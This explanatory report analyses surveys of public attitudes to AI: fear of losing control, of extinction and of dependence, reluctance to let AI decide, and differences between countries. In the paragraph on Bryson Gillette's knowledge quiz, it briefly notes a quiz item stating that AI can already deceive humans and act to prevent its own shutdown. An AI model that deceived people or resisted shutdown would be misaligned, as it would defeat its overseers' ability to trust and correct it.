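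The Future of Life Institute published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) in October 2025, the same month it called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for it between 29 September and 5 October, by text message and through an online panel. In the full results, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% thought companies should either never develop superhuman AI or wait until it is proven safe and controllable. That includes the 30% who said never.

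The AI Policy Institute's third statement makes nearly the same demand, and 82% of respondents agreed with it. Bryson Gillette's respondents chose from several positions, so those who only mildly favoured caution could pick something else. The surveys also took place eight months apart, and one covered all adults while the other covered likely voters. Even so, Bryson Gillette's lower figure is probably the better guide to how many Americans would hold to this position when given alternatives.

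Before answering, Bryson Gillette's respondents read that superhuman AI could improve itself and "outmaneuver human organizations", and that many researchers thought it might arrive within months or even weeks of AI that matched human experts. They also read that supporters expected "enormous benefits". Respondents needed some explanation because few people have a settled view of a technology that doesn't exist. But the results describe the opinions of people who had just read this account, which most Americans haven't read.

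Respondents then rated six reasons not to build superhuman AI. Extinction and AI becoming impossible to control were each considered good reasons by 66%, and the replacement of human decision-making by 65%. The Future of Life Institute announced "replacement" and "extinction" as top reasons, but only five points separated the highest-rated reason from the lowest. The share who thought each was a bad reason also varied little, from 22% to 24%. Many respondents may have judged the list as a whole instead of weighing each danger separately.

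In the same survey, 67% called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% called losing control a good reason not to. Since these figures add up to 133%, at least 33% of respondents must have given both answers. The survey therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of Americans reject superhuman AI because they fear losing control.

The institute claims that only 5% support the status quo, but that figure includes only people who want development "as quickly as possible", not those who would let companies proceed through normal business processes. In Bryson Gillette's tables, the two groups total 16% for superhuman AI and 17% for expert-level AI, although the firm's summary puts the expert-level figure at just under one in ten.

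| Poll | Who answered, and when | What it asked | Result | What this measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Worry about survival |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same | Which concerns you more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous agents doing so? | 52% people, 33% agents | Misuse compared with AI acting alone |
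| AP-NORC (Labow) | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very | Control as a goal |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | Same | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast | General unease |
| CBS News | Americans, September 2026 | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do | Worry about AI acting alone |
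| Politico (The Express Tribune) | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | Perceived risk of extinction |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | 2,545 adults, 9–13 October 2026 | How great is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high | Perceived risk of extinction |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | Same | How great is the risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI? | 62% high | Dependence on AI |
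| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Should the most powerful systems have a guaranteed off switch? | 86% agree | Control as a goal |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | Is the risk of losing control serious, and should Congress ensure it is addressed? | 84% agree | Worry about control, plus a demand for action |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | Eight questions on federal oversight | 59% to 78% in favour | Support for regulation |
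| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Is AI becoming impossible to control a good reason not to build superhuman AI? | 66% good reason | Weight given to loss of control |
| Bryson Gillette | Same | Under what conditions, if any, should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never, or only once proven safe and controllable | Caution about superhuman AI |

*The questions are paraphrases.*

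The pollsters asked people to estimate probabilities or levels of risk mainly for extinction, and when they asked about control, it was mainly to find out whether people want it. None of these questions covered how likely people think humans are to lose control of AI.

### Control compared with jobs and other worries

The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll gives the most useful ranking because respondents rated each danger separately on the same scale. The share calling each a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% for growing economic inequality and 33% for extinction.

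The three-point gap between jobs and decisions is small, and the hacking item is ambiguous. Some respondents may have pictured a criminal with a powerful tool, while others may have remembered OpenAI's agents and pictured a program acting alone. The public's greatest worry about AI might therefore be partly about control, but the question doesn't distinguish between these interpretations.

Other surveys that asked about a list of issues also found that people rated control and jobs about equally. AP-NORC found nearly equal support for human control and for protecting workers. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% thought that AI systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, and 61% said the same of mass unemployment. But when other pollsters had people pick a single worry, more chose jobs and the economy than control. Many people may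 fear the two dangers about equally but expect unemployment sooner, which would explain both results.

A poll that asks people only for their main concern about AI can miss their worries about losing control of it. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to exterminate humanity, and said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

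Americans are much less concerned about extinction than about everyday harms. In YouGov's March survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy, compared with 41% about its ending the human race. Government surveillance, which threatens autonomy even if humans keep control of AI, concerned 76%.

Answers to the broadest poll questions reveal little about whether Americans fear losing control of AI. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected it to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. People could give either negative answer because they worry about AI's effect on homework, electricity bills or human survival.

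### Party, age, sex and AI use

Democrats and Republicans mostly agree that people should control AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted an off switch, and AP-NORC found similar shares in both parties giving high priority to human control. They differ more about whether AI is dangerous now. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The gap was largest in a September survey reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

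One explanation is that Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax". His supporters can agree with him and still want an off switch in case he is wrong. But Politico's poll suggests that his influence has limits. The Blaze reported that 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Kamala Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two groups differed mainly at the next level of concern, where 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters saw a significant risk.

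Polls conflict on whether younger or older Americans worry more about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern outweighed excitement for 41% of voters under 35 and 73% of those aged 65 and over. Younger voters were also less likely to want an off switch, though 74% still did. But Pointer reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 70% of adults under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over thought AI was developing too fast. The story describes them as wanting AI slowed down, which is a reasonable guess, but respondents weren't asked that. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

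Timing doesn't explain the conflict. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. That survey ran in June and July, close to the AI Policy Institute's. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes toward AI had become less favorable this year, especially among young adults. The AP-NORC, ABC/Post/Ipsos and Annenberg surveys all found more general unease among younger adults. These surveys used probability samples, so they deserve more trust than the AI Policy Institute's opt-in panel, whose age groups may have contained only about 200 people each.

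There is too little evidence to say which generation worries more about losing control of AI. Young adults may be pessimistic mainly about work, since 69% of those under 30 in the Annenberg survey expected AI to harm employment, compared with 50% of those aged 65 and over. They may also worry more about people depending on AI than about AI escaping human control. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 67% of adults under 50 saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, compared with 62% of all adults.

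Women are more cautious about AI than men are. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 16% of adults were content for companies to develop superhuman AI under current conditions, and 66% of that group were men. Since men are about half the population, that works out to roughly 21% of men and 11% of women.

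People who use AI a lot are more hopeful about it. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Experience may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. But 69% of heavy users expected AI to harm privacy and 57% expected it to harm employment, almost the same as among non-users. The survey had no question about control.

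Bryson Gillette tested what people *knew* about AI and found the reverse pattern. Among those with high scores, 77% thought that AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52% of those with low scores. For the risk of extinction, the figures were 79% and 48%. The Future of Life Institute takes this to mean that better-informed people demand tighter safeguards. But respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so people who already believed AI was hard to control were more likely to count as knowledgeable. People who *described themselves* as having advanced or expert knowledge were among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 46%. Among those who worked in AI, the figure was 52%.

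## How much decision-making are people willing to hand to AI?

Americans use AI more than they did two years ago, but few want it to make important decisions about people. In September 2026, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reported on a National AI Opinion Monitor survey of 5,154 US adults. Of those surveyed, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who is hired, admitted to college, released on parole, given a loan or prioritized for a medical procedure.

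The respondents came from an online opt-in panel, so the 72% may be somewhat high even after weighting. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI and only 23% used it regularly. The choice of panel is less likely to explain people's reluctance to let AI decide. Frequent internet users tend to worry less about AI, so having too many of them in the sample should, if anything, overstate how many people would give AI the final say.

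### Assisting and deciding

AI *assists* when it supplies information or a recommendation and a person makes the decision, and it *decides* when its output takes effect without anyone's approval. For example, a bank's software assists if a loan officer reads its score alongside the application and can overrule it, but it decides if a low score triggers a rejection letter.

More people accept AI as an assistant than as the decision-maker, but they are still a minority. In the Rutgers survey, 34% would let AI assist with hiring without making the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with parole. For each of the five decisions in the survey, between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all.

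People are more relaxed about some other tasks. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 78% of respondents in the June 2026 Pew survey were open to AI translating for patients: 26% would let it work alone, and 52% wanted a human to do a final review. But only 5% would let AI decide health insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part in them.

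The stakes don't fully explain this difference, because a bad translation in a hospital can also do serious harm. But a patient can often tell that a translation makes no sense and ask again, while someone whose insurer refuses a claim may never learn what went wrong. Insurers also save money when they refuse claims, so some respondents may distrust the insurer more than the software.

Some poll questions leave AI's role unclear. A March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found that 36% of adults supported the military using AI to select targets, while 51% opposed it. It seems unlikely that people are several times more willing to let AI choose military targets than job candidates, so some supporters probably took "select" to mean proposing a target to an officer.

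The two roles also overlap in practice. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, a program picks out 20, and a recruiter reads those 20 applications and chooses one. The recruiter makes the final choice, but the program has rejected 480 people whose applications nobody read. Similarly, a reviewer with 30 seconds per case may approve nearly everything the software recommends. Someone who tells a pollster that AI may "assist" with hiring might object to both. Assistance may also weaken human review over time if reviewers lose skill, as the clinicians in the tumour study did.

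Far more people agree that they should know when AI is evaluating them. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, 76% wanted companies to disclose when it makes decisions about customers, and 77% wanted schools to disclose when it evaluates students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any one of these. Disclosure is easy to support because it doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it also doesn't give a rejected applicant the right to have a person review her case.

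Fairness is another concern. In a poll for the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups that campaigns on this issue, 75% of adults said they would require companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that it does not discriminate (Voss, 2026, *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias*). People who want no AI in these decisions could also support the requirement, so the result doesn't show that 75% would accept AI decisions once a company had provided the proof.

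### Would people accept a more accurate machine?

The March Quinnipiac University poll asked 1,397 adults to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. In that case, 81% would prefer to rely on both AI and a human, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone. Brian O'Neill, the Quinnipiac computer scientist, thought the wish for a human second opinion reflected a lack of trust in AI. In the same poll, 76% thought they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, so some respondents might not have believed that the tool was more accurate, even when told to suppose it was proven.

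But someone who fully accepted the proof could still choose the combination. Suppose the AI misses 5 tumours in every 100 and a radiologist misses 10. If their mistakes are unrelated and either can flag a tumour, together they miss only 0.5 in every 100 (5% × 10%), although they also raise more false alarms. But if the radiologist makes the final decision and sometimes overrules the AI when it is right, the pair could do worse than the AI alone. Quinnipiac didn't tell respondents how accurate the pair would be, so they had to guess.

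Others may want a human for reasons mostly unrelated to accuracy. A doctor can explain what a shadow on a scan means, see that the patient is frightened, and be held responsible for a mistake.

Several other results suggest that people care about more than accuracy. Yam and colleagues report that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI being used in their own healthcare for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, but only 36% expected such uses to worsen patients' health. At least 24% were therefore uncomfortable without expecting worse health outcomes. Some of them may have been worried about privacy or their relationship with their doctor, since about half of respondents expected AI to make each of these worse.

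*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.3% of respondents to a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey in October 2025 agreed that generative AI, which produces text and images, can make the right decisions without human supervision. That is more than double the share who would give AI the final call on any of the decisions in the Rutgers survey. The comparison is only suggestive, because the samples and dates differ and someone who trusts AI to choose a recipe might not trust it to judge a prisoner.

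People are also wary of AI where accuracy is hard to define, as with religious advice, which can't be checked the way a weather forecast can. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 74% thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 61% said the same of identifying criminal suspects. But 73% thought it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two-thirds wanted it to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love.

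In *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, Kennedy (2025) found that people leaned negative when they imagined learning that AI had been involved in works such as a song or a painting, though many had no opinion either way. A song can't be inaccurate in the way a diagnosis can, so some listeners may instead dislike being misled about who made it.

A better question about scans would state how accurate each option is. A pollster could tell everyone that the AI alone finds 95 of every 100 tumours, then tell a random half that the AI and a radiologist together find 97 and the other half that they find 93. People who believe the figures and care only about accuracy would choose the pair in the first group and the AI alone in the second. Anyone in the second group who chose the pair would be accepting two more missed tumours in every 100 to keep a human involved. The pollster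 could then widen the gap to see how much accuracy people would give up.

Respondents would also need to say how many tumours they thought each option would actually find. Otherwise, researchers couldn't distinguish people who doubted the figures from people who valued human judgement. The question should also mention the drawbacks of using a human reader. Quinnipiac's didn't, but a patient might accept AI alone if waiting for a radiologist took another three weeks.

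In the same Quinnipiac poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program supervised them directly, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule, while 15% would be willing. This is harder to explain by distrust of AI's accuracy, because errors in a work schedule are usually minor. Many of the 80% may have objected to taking orders from a machine. They might also have doubted that it would make allowances when a child was ill.

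### What people expect AI to do to their own abilities

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) surveyed a probability sample of 1,005 adults in July 2025. It asked whether AI would change 12 human capacities for the better or worse by 2035, using questions it had earlier put to invited experts. For all 12, more people expected negative change than positive. The table shows the three capacities most relevant to autonomy, plus the ones that the most and fewest people expected to change for the worse.

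| Capacity | More negative change | More positive change | About equal | Little or no change | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual agency | 49% | 11% | 23% | 6% | 12% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 48% | 16% | 22% | 4% | 10% |
| Thinking deeply about complex concepts | 53% | 14% | 16% | 5% | 12% |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 55% | 9% | 19% | 6% | 10% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 38% | 24% | 23% | 5% | 11% |

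The center defined agency as the ability to act independently in the world. Decision-making and deep thinking are closer to competence, which people need in order to use that independence. A person who can't compare two mortgages is free to choose either, but she will probably take whichever one a chatbot recommends.

Nearly half of respondents expected harm to agency and to decision-making, but only 25% expected mostly bad changes to the "essence of being human" as a whole. Another 41% expected good and bad changes in fairly equal measure, 9% expected mostly good ones, and 20% didn't know. Respondents answered this general question before they saw the list of capacities, so some may not yet have thought about deep thinking or empathy.

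The wording may also have made the specific answers more negative. The center asked people to imagine how "deepening interactions" with AI might affect "our human operating system, our essence", which makes the change sound profound. Pew's plainer question about problem-solving produced a much smaller gap, with 38% expecting AI to make people worse at it and 29% better. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren't Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) covers a survey that asked about solving problems and making difficult decisions. Opinion on both leaned negative, though it was slightly more balanced than opinion on creative thinking and relationships. All three surveys found more pessimism than optimism, but Pew's result suggests that the 32-point gap on decision-making in the Elon poll may overstate how lopsided opinion is.

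The two surveys' results are closer on creative thinking. Pew found that 53% expected AI to make people worse at it and 16% expected it to make them better. Among Elon's respondents, 45% expected AI to do more harm than good to innovative thinking and creativity, and 17% expected more good than harm.

More educated people were more likely to expect harm, which the Imagining the Digital Future Center found striking because such people are usually more optimistic about new technology. Majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (63%) and Republicans (55%) saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's report on the October 2026 ABC/Post/Ipsos poll.

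About six in ten people also told Pew they wanted more control over AI in their own lives, while 17% were comfortable with the amount they had and 21% weren't sure. Nearly three-quarters would let AI assist them at least a little with day-to-day tasks, so at least roughly a third must have wanted both help and more control. "More control" could mean a button that removes AI summaries from a search page, or a right to refuse an automated job interview. Respondents probably weren't thinking of shutting down a rogue superintelligence, since the question was about their own lives.

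### Why use and unease can rise together

More people used AI between April 2025 and March 2026, even as more came to expect harm from it. Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share who used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%. Part of the second increase came from people making up their minds, as the share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by four.

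The simplest explanation is that people worry about uses of AI other than their own. Someone can ask a chatbot how to remove a wine stain and still not want AI to decide whether his brother gets parole.

Some people also have little choice about using AI. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required it. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, said people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us".

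AI can also benefit each user while harming everyone collectively. A student who has a chatbot write his essays saves an evening. If all his classmates do the same, the class learns less and good marks mean little, but he would fall behind if he alone stopped. He can therefore keep using the chatbot and, without contradiction, wish that nobody had it. The Wisconsin survey fits this explanation, since 48.6% of respondents saw AI as very risky for society but only 24.1% saw it as very risky for themselves. People may also be overconfident about avoiding harms that they expect others to suffer.

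There are also reasons why unease might rise with use. People who use AI more are exposed to more of its mistakes, and Eom and colleagues found that 53.3% had received a wrong answer from AI that sounded real. AI also becomes harder to avoid as more institutions adopt it. A job applicant who dislikes automated screening can apply elsewhere if one employer uses it, but not if they all do.

The Rutgers survey suggests that people who use AI every day are almost as likely to worry about it as people who don't. It found that 48% of daily users were worried, compared with 50% of all adults. Daily users made up 27% of the sample, so about 51% of everyone else was worried. In the Annenberg survey, however, heavy users were much less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country. Both findings can be true, because a person can expect AI to do the country some good overall and still worry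 about it.

Not every survey shows AI use rising. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people in February–March and June–July 2026. The share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who hadn't used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. The end of the school year can't be the whole explanation, since near-daily use also fell among people aged 65 and over, from 17% to 11%. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country barely changed, but opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. Evidently, use of AI and unease about it don't always change together, at least over a few months.

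### Reliance that people do not notice

Surveys can only record the AI use that people know about. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure. Some who said no may have read one without realising what it was. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 17% thought that AI had no impact at all on their day-to-day lives, though some of them presumably scroll through feeds that AI ranks. In the same poll, 28% said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had generated it, a figure that leaves out anyone who shared one and never found out.

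Using AI often doesn't seem to make people better at judging claims about it. Rutgers University reports that 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right on average and the full sample got 48%. If the only options were "accurate" and "inaccurate", random guessing would have done about as well.

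The distinction between assisting and deciding also misses much private reliance on AI. Quinnipiac found that 20% of adults had used AI for medical advice and 15% for personal advice, but not how often they followed it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, and later whether to leave her husband, and follows its advice both times. By that distinction, she made both decisions and AI only assisted. If she no longer feels able to make such a choice without asking, she has lost some of the competence her autonomy depends on. But she could still truthfully tell a pollster that she would never let AI decide anything important.

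Researchers would have to observe behaviour to detect reliance on AI that people don't notice in themselves. They could give participants AI advice that contains deliberate errors and count how often participants follow it, or take the AI away after several months and see how well participants manage alone. Asking participants beforehand how much they rely on AI, then comparing their answers with their behaviour, would show how much of their reliance they had missed.

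## How do views differ between countries?

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports whether people in 25 countries are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across these countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Greece, Australia and Brazil were more concerned than excited. The share was 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

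This general concern may not be about losing control of AI, and there are no comparable national figures on how likely people think that is. Academic research doesn't fill this gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, was "almost absent" from the empirical studies. Only 10.4% of the 251 studies compared several countries, while 28.3% covered the United States.

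### The nearest evidence on control

In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, India, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico. Public First, the London firm that later polled for Politico, ran the survey. Slightly more than a third of those surveyed counted the development of AI among their biggest worries for the coming five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security. Losing human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with unemployment and misuse, and many respondents described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. If they came up with that phrase themselves, it is better evidence that they fear losing control than agreement with a pollster's statement would be.

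These results combine all 15 countries, so they don't show where the fear is common. It could rank high overall because many Canadians and Germans share it, even if few Nigerians do.

Politico's September 2026 poll compares views in different countries, but only Western ones and only on human extinction. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain. According to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), on the Ukrainian-language news site Irtafax, 55% to 65% of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 22% to 33% thought the risk very low or nonexistent.

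Americans stand out mainly for how strongly they fear AI. In the United States, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries, including the United States. But in France, Britain and Canada, as in the United States, close to two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports. Support for pausing AI development ranged only from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. In several countries, most people also said they would accept falling behind other countries for a safer approach.

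### Why general concern is a poor substitute

Broader surveys are a risky basis for guessing how Indians or South Koreans feel about losing control of AI. In Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), a survey of 37 countries, South Koreans were among the most likely to expect AI to destroy jobs and widen inequality. Yet 61% were equally concerned and excited about AI and 21% were mainly excited, which leaves at most 18% who were mainly concerned. Since general concern doesn't show whether South Koreans expect job losses, it is unlikely to show whether they expect to lose control.

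About half of Brazilians were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, but in Public First's survey, only Nigerians, Vietnamese and Indians were more likely than Brazilians to think AI would make society better. A Brazilian could hold both views, for example if she expects AI to improve hospitals but dislikes how much AI there is on her phone. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of Brazilians.

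In September 2026, two surveys of 37 countries seemed to contradict each other. Pew found that Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. But *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the countries Gallup polled. Gallup's own report, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), adds that worry was high in Western countries.

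Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, which could explain much of the difference. Suppose that 34 people in a group are mainly concerned, 16 are mainly excited and 42 feel both equally, as in Pew's 2025 medians. If they could answer only "positive" or "negative", positive answers would outnumber negative ones if at least 31 of the 42 leaned positive. People may also have had different things in mind when answering Gallup's question than when answering Pew's, since a person can enjoy using AI and still worry about its spread.

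### The British "Scary Robots" study

The survey in *Scary Robots*, conducted in Britain before ChatGPT's release, is one of the few to test several stories about AI side by side. Cave and colleagues invited all of the more than 20,000 members of an online market-research panel that GfK ran for the BBC, and 1,078, or about one in twenty, completed the survey. As with other opt-in panels, technology enthusiasts may have been overrepresented even after weighting.

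The study tested four hopes about AI, each paired with a fear of what might happen if the hope went wrong. The pairs came from an earlier analysis of stories about intelligent machines in the English-speaking West. Respondents saw all eight in random order, without labels such as "hope" or "fear". They rated their feelings about each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and the table counts scores of 1–3 as concerned and 8–10 as excited.

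| Story | What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | Transform medicine so that we could live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Ease (hope) | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
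| Obsolescence (fear) | Make us over-reliant and replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Gratification (hope) | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation (fear) | Please us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance (hope) | Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising (fear) | Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

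Ease and Obsolescence describe much the same development, because we rely on computers more if they do more of our tasks. Yet only 13% of respondents were concerned about Ease, which sounds pleasant, while 51% were concerned about Obsolescence, which sounds unpleasant and also mentions replacing people. Wording may also affect answers in surveys about autonomy, because a pollster can describe the same handover of decisions as help or as dependence.

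The Uprising item comes closest to loss of control but doesn't quite describe it, because a computer could be more powerful than people and still obey them. One respondent, asked only to explain AI to a friend, wrote that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over".

In the study, 61.8% of people also said they did not feel able to influence how AI develops. When asked why, 29.6% said nobody had sought or wanted their views, and about 30% said they lacked the expertise. Others thought technology would advance whatever anyone did, or that they were too old to matter ("Who is going to listen to an 80 year old?"). A few saw some hope in choosing carefully which AI products to buy.

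These people felt that they had lost their say to other people rather than to machines. Their sense of powerlessness was also unrelated to which of the eight stories they had heard, so tales of robot uprisings don't seem to have caused it. Some of it probably had little to do with AI, since one respondent asked how the average person could influence the future at all. The researchers would have needed to ask the same question about another technology, such as nuclear power, to separate powerlessness about AI from a more general powerlessness.

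Many people in Britain still worry about AI, according to more recent surveys, but the questions were different, so the results can't show whether fear of powerful computers has grown. In April, King's College London surveyed 2,000 members of the public for *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), and 41% said they were afraid of AI, while 24% thought it was positive for humanity. The Office for National Statistics (2026) has asked adults in Great Britain since November 2023 whether AI will benefit them. By June 2026, the share who agreed had hardly changed (from 38% to 36%), but the share who disagreed had risen from 14% to roughly a quarter. The share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%, so many undecided people seem to have come to think AI won't benefit them.

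### Why countries might differ

**Economic expectations** explain part of the pattern. Pew found that worries about jobs and inequality tend to be greater in countries with higher GDP per person. GZERO Media links optimism in developing countries to hopes of growth and opportunity. An office worker in Toronto may fear losing a good job to AI, while a shopkeeper in Lagos may hope to use it for accounting he could never afford before.

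Younger populations don't fully explain why poorer countries are more optimistic about AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies were more trusting and accepting of AI even after the researchers accounted for age and education. But in some middle-income countries, around four in ten people or more told Pew they were unsure how AI would affect jobs, so some of the apparent calm in poorer countries may come from people who haven't formed a view. South Korea is a rich country where people expect heavy job losses, yet few are mainly concerned about AI.

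**Trust in government** could affect fears of losing control of AI more than fears of losing jobs. People who believe that their government can restrain AI companies have less reason to expect machines to escape human control. Stanford HAI's annual review, the *AI Index Report 2026*, found that people in Southeast Asia trusted their own governments most to regulate AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more sceptical. Biały and colleagues note that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI systems. A link between trust in government and less fear of losing control is plausible, but comparing regions can't establish it, because Southeast Asia differs from Europe in many other ways. It would be more convincing if, within each country, people who trusted their government also worried less about losing control.

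People who trust the state to control AI may give little thought to how the state might use AI to limit their autonomy. In countries where criticizing the government is risky, some people may also tell interviewers that they trust it when they don't.

Even in countries where people are hopeful about AI, they usually want it regulated. In the Melbourne Business School survey, 70% of people said AI needed regulation, including majorities in almost every country. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which covers a year of surveys in many countries, found a gap between people's trust in AI products and their trust in the companies behind them. People's trust in a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to who they think should control it.

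**Stories about machines** are a popular explanation for differences between countries, and some results fit it. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compared Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States with five countries in western Europe. The Social Europe commentary *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI already harmed society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. English-speaking countries share films, news and social media, so alarming stories may spread easily between them.

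Films and old stories can't easily explain why concern about AI differs between countries. Italians and Greeks watch many of the same films as Britons, and they were about as concerned as Americans in Pew's 2025 survey. Much of continental Europe also seems undecided rather than calm. According to Social Europe, 41% to 45% of Germans, French, Poles, Italians and Hungarians gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Old stories also can't easily explain sudden changes, such as the rise between 2025 and 2026 in the share of people who were mainly concerned, which was nine points in Sweden and eight in Poland. Recent news or experience with AI is a likelier cause. When 622 people described AI in their own words for *Scary Robots*, only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those mentioned *The Terminator*, though people may not notice how much a film has influenced them.

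**Who answers a survey** may create differences between countries that don't exist in their populations. An online panel in India or Nigeria misses people without internet access, who are often poorer, older or rural. Outside the United States, Pew avoids much of this problem by interviewing people mostly by phone or face to face.

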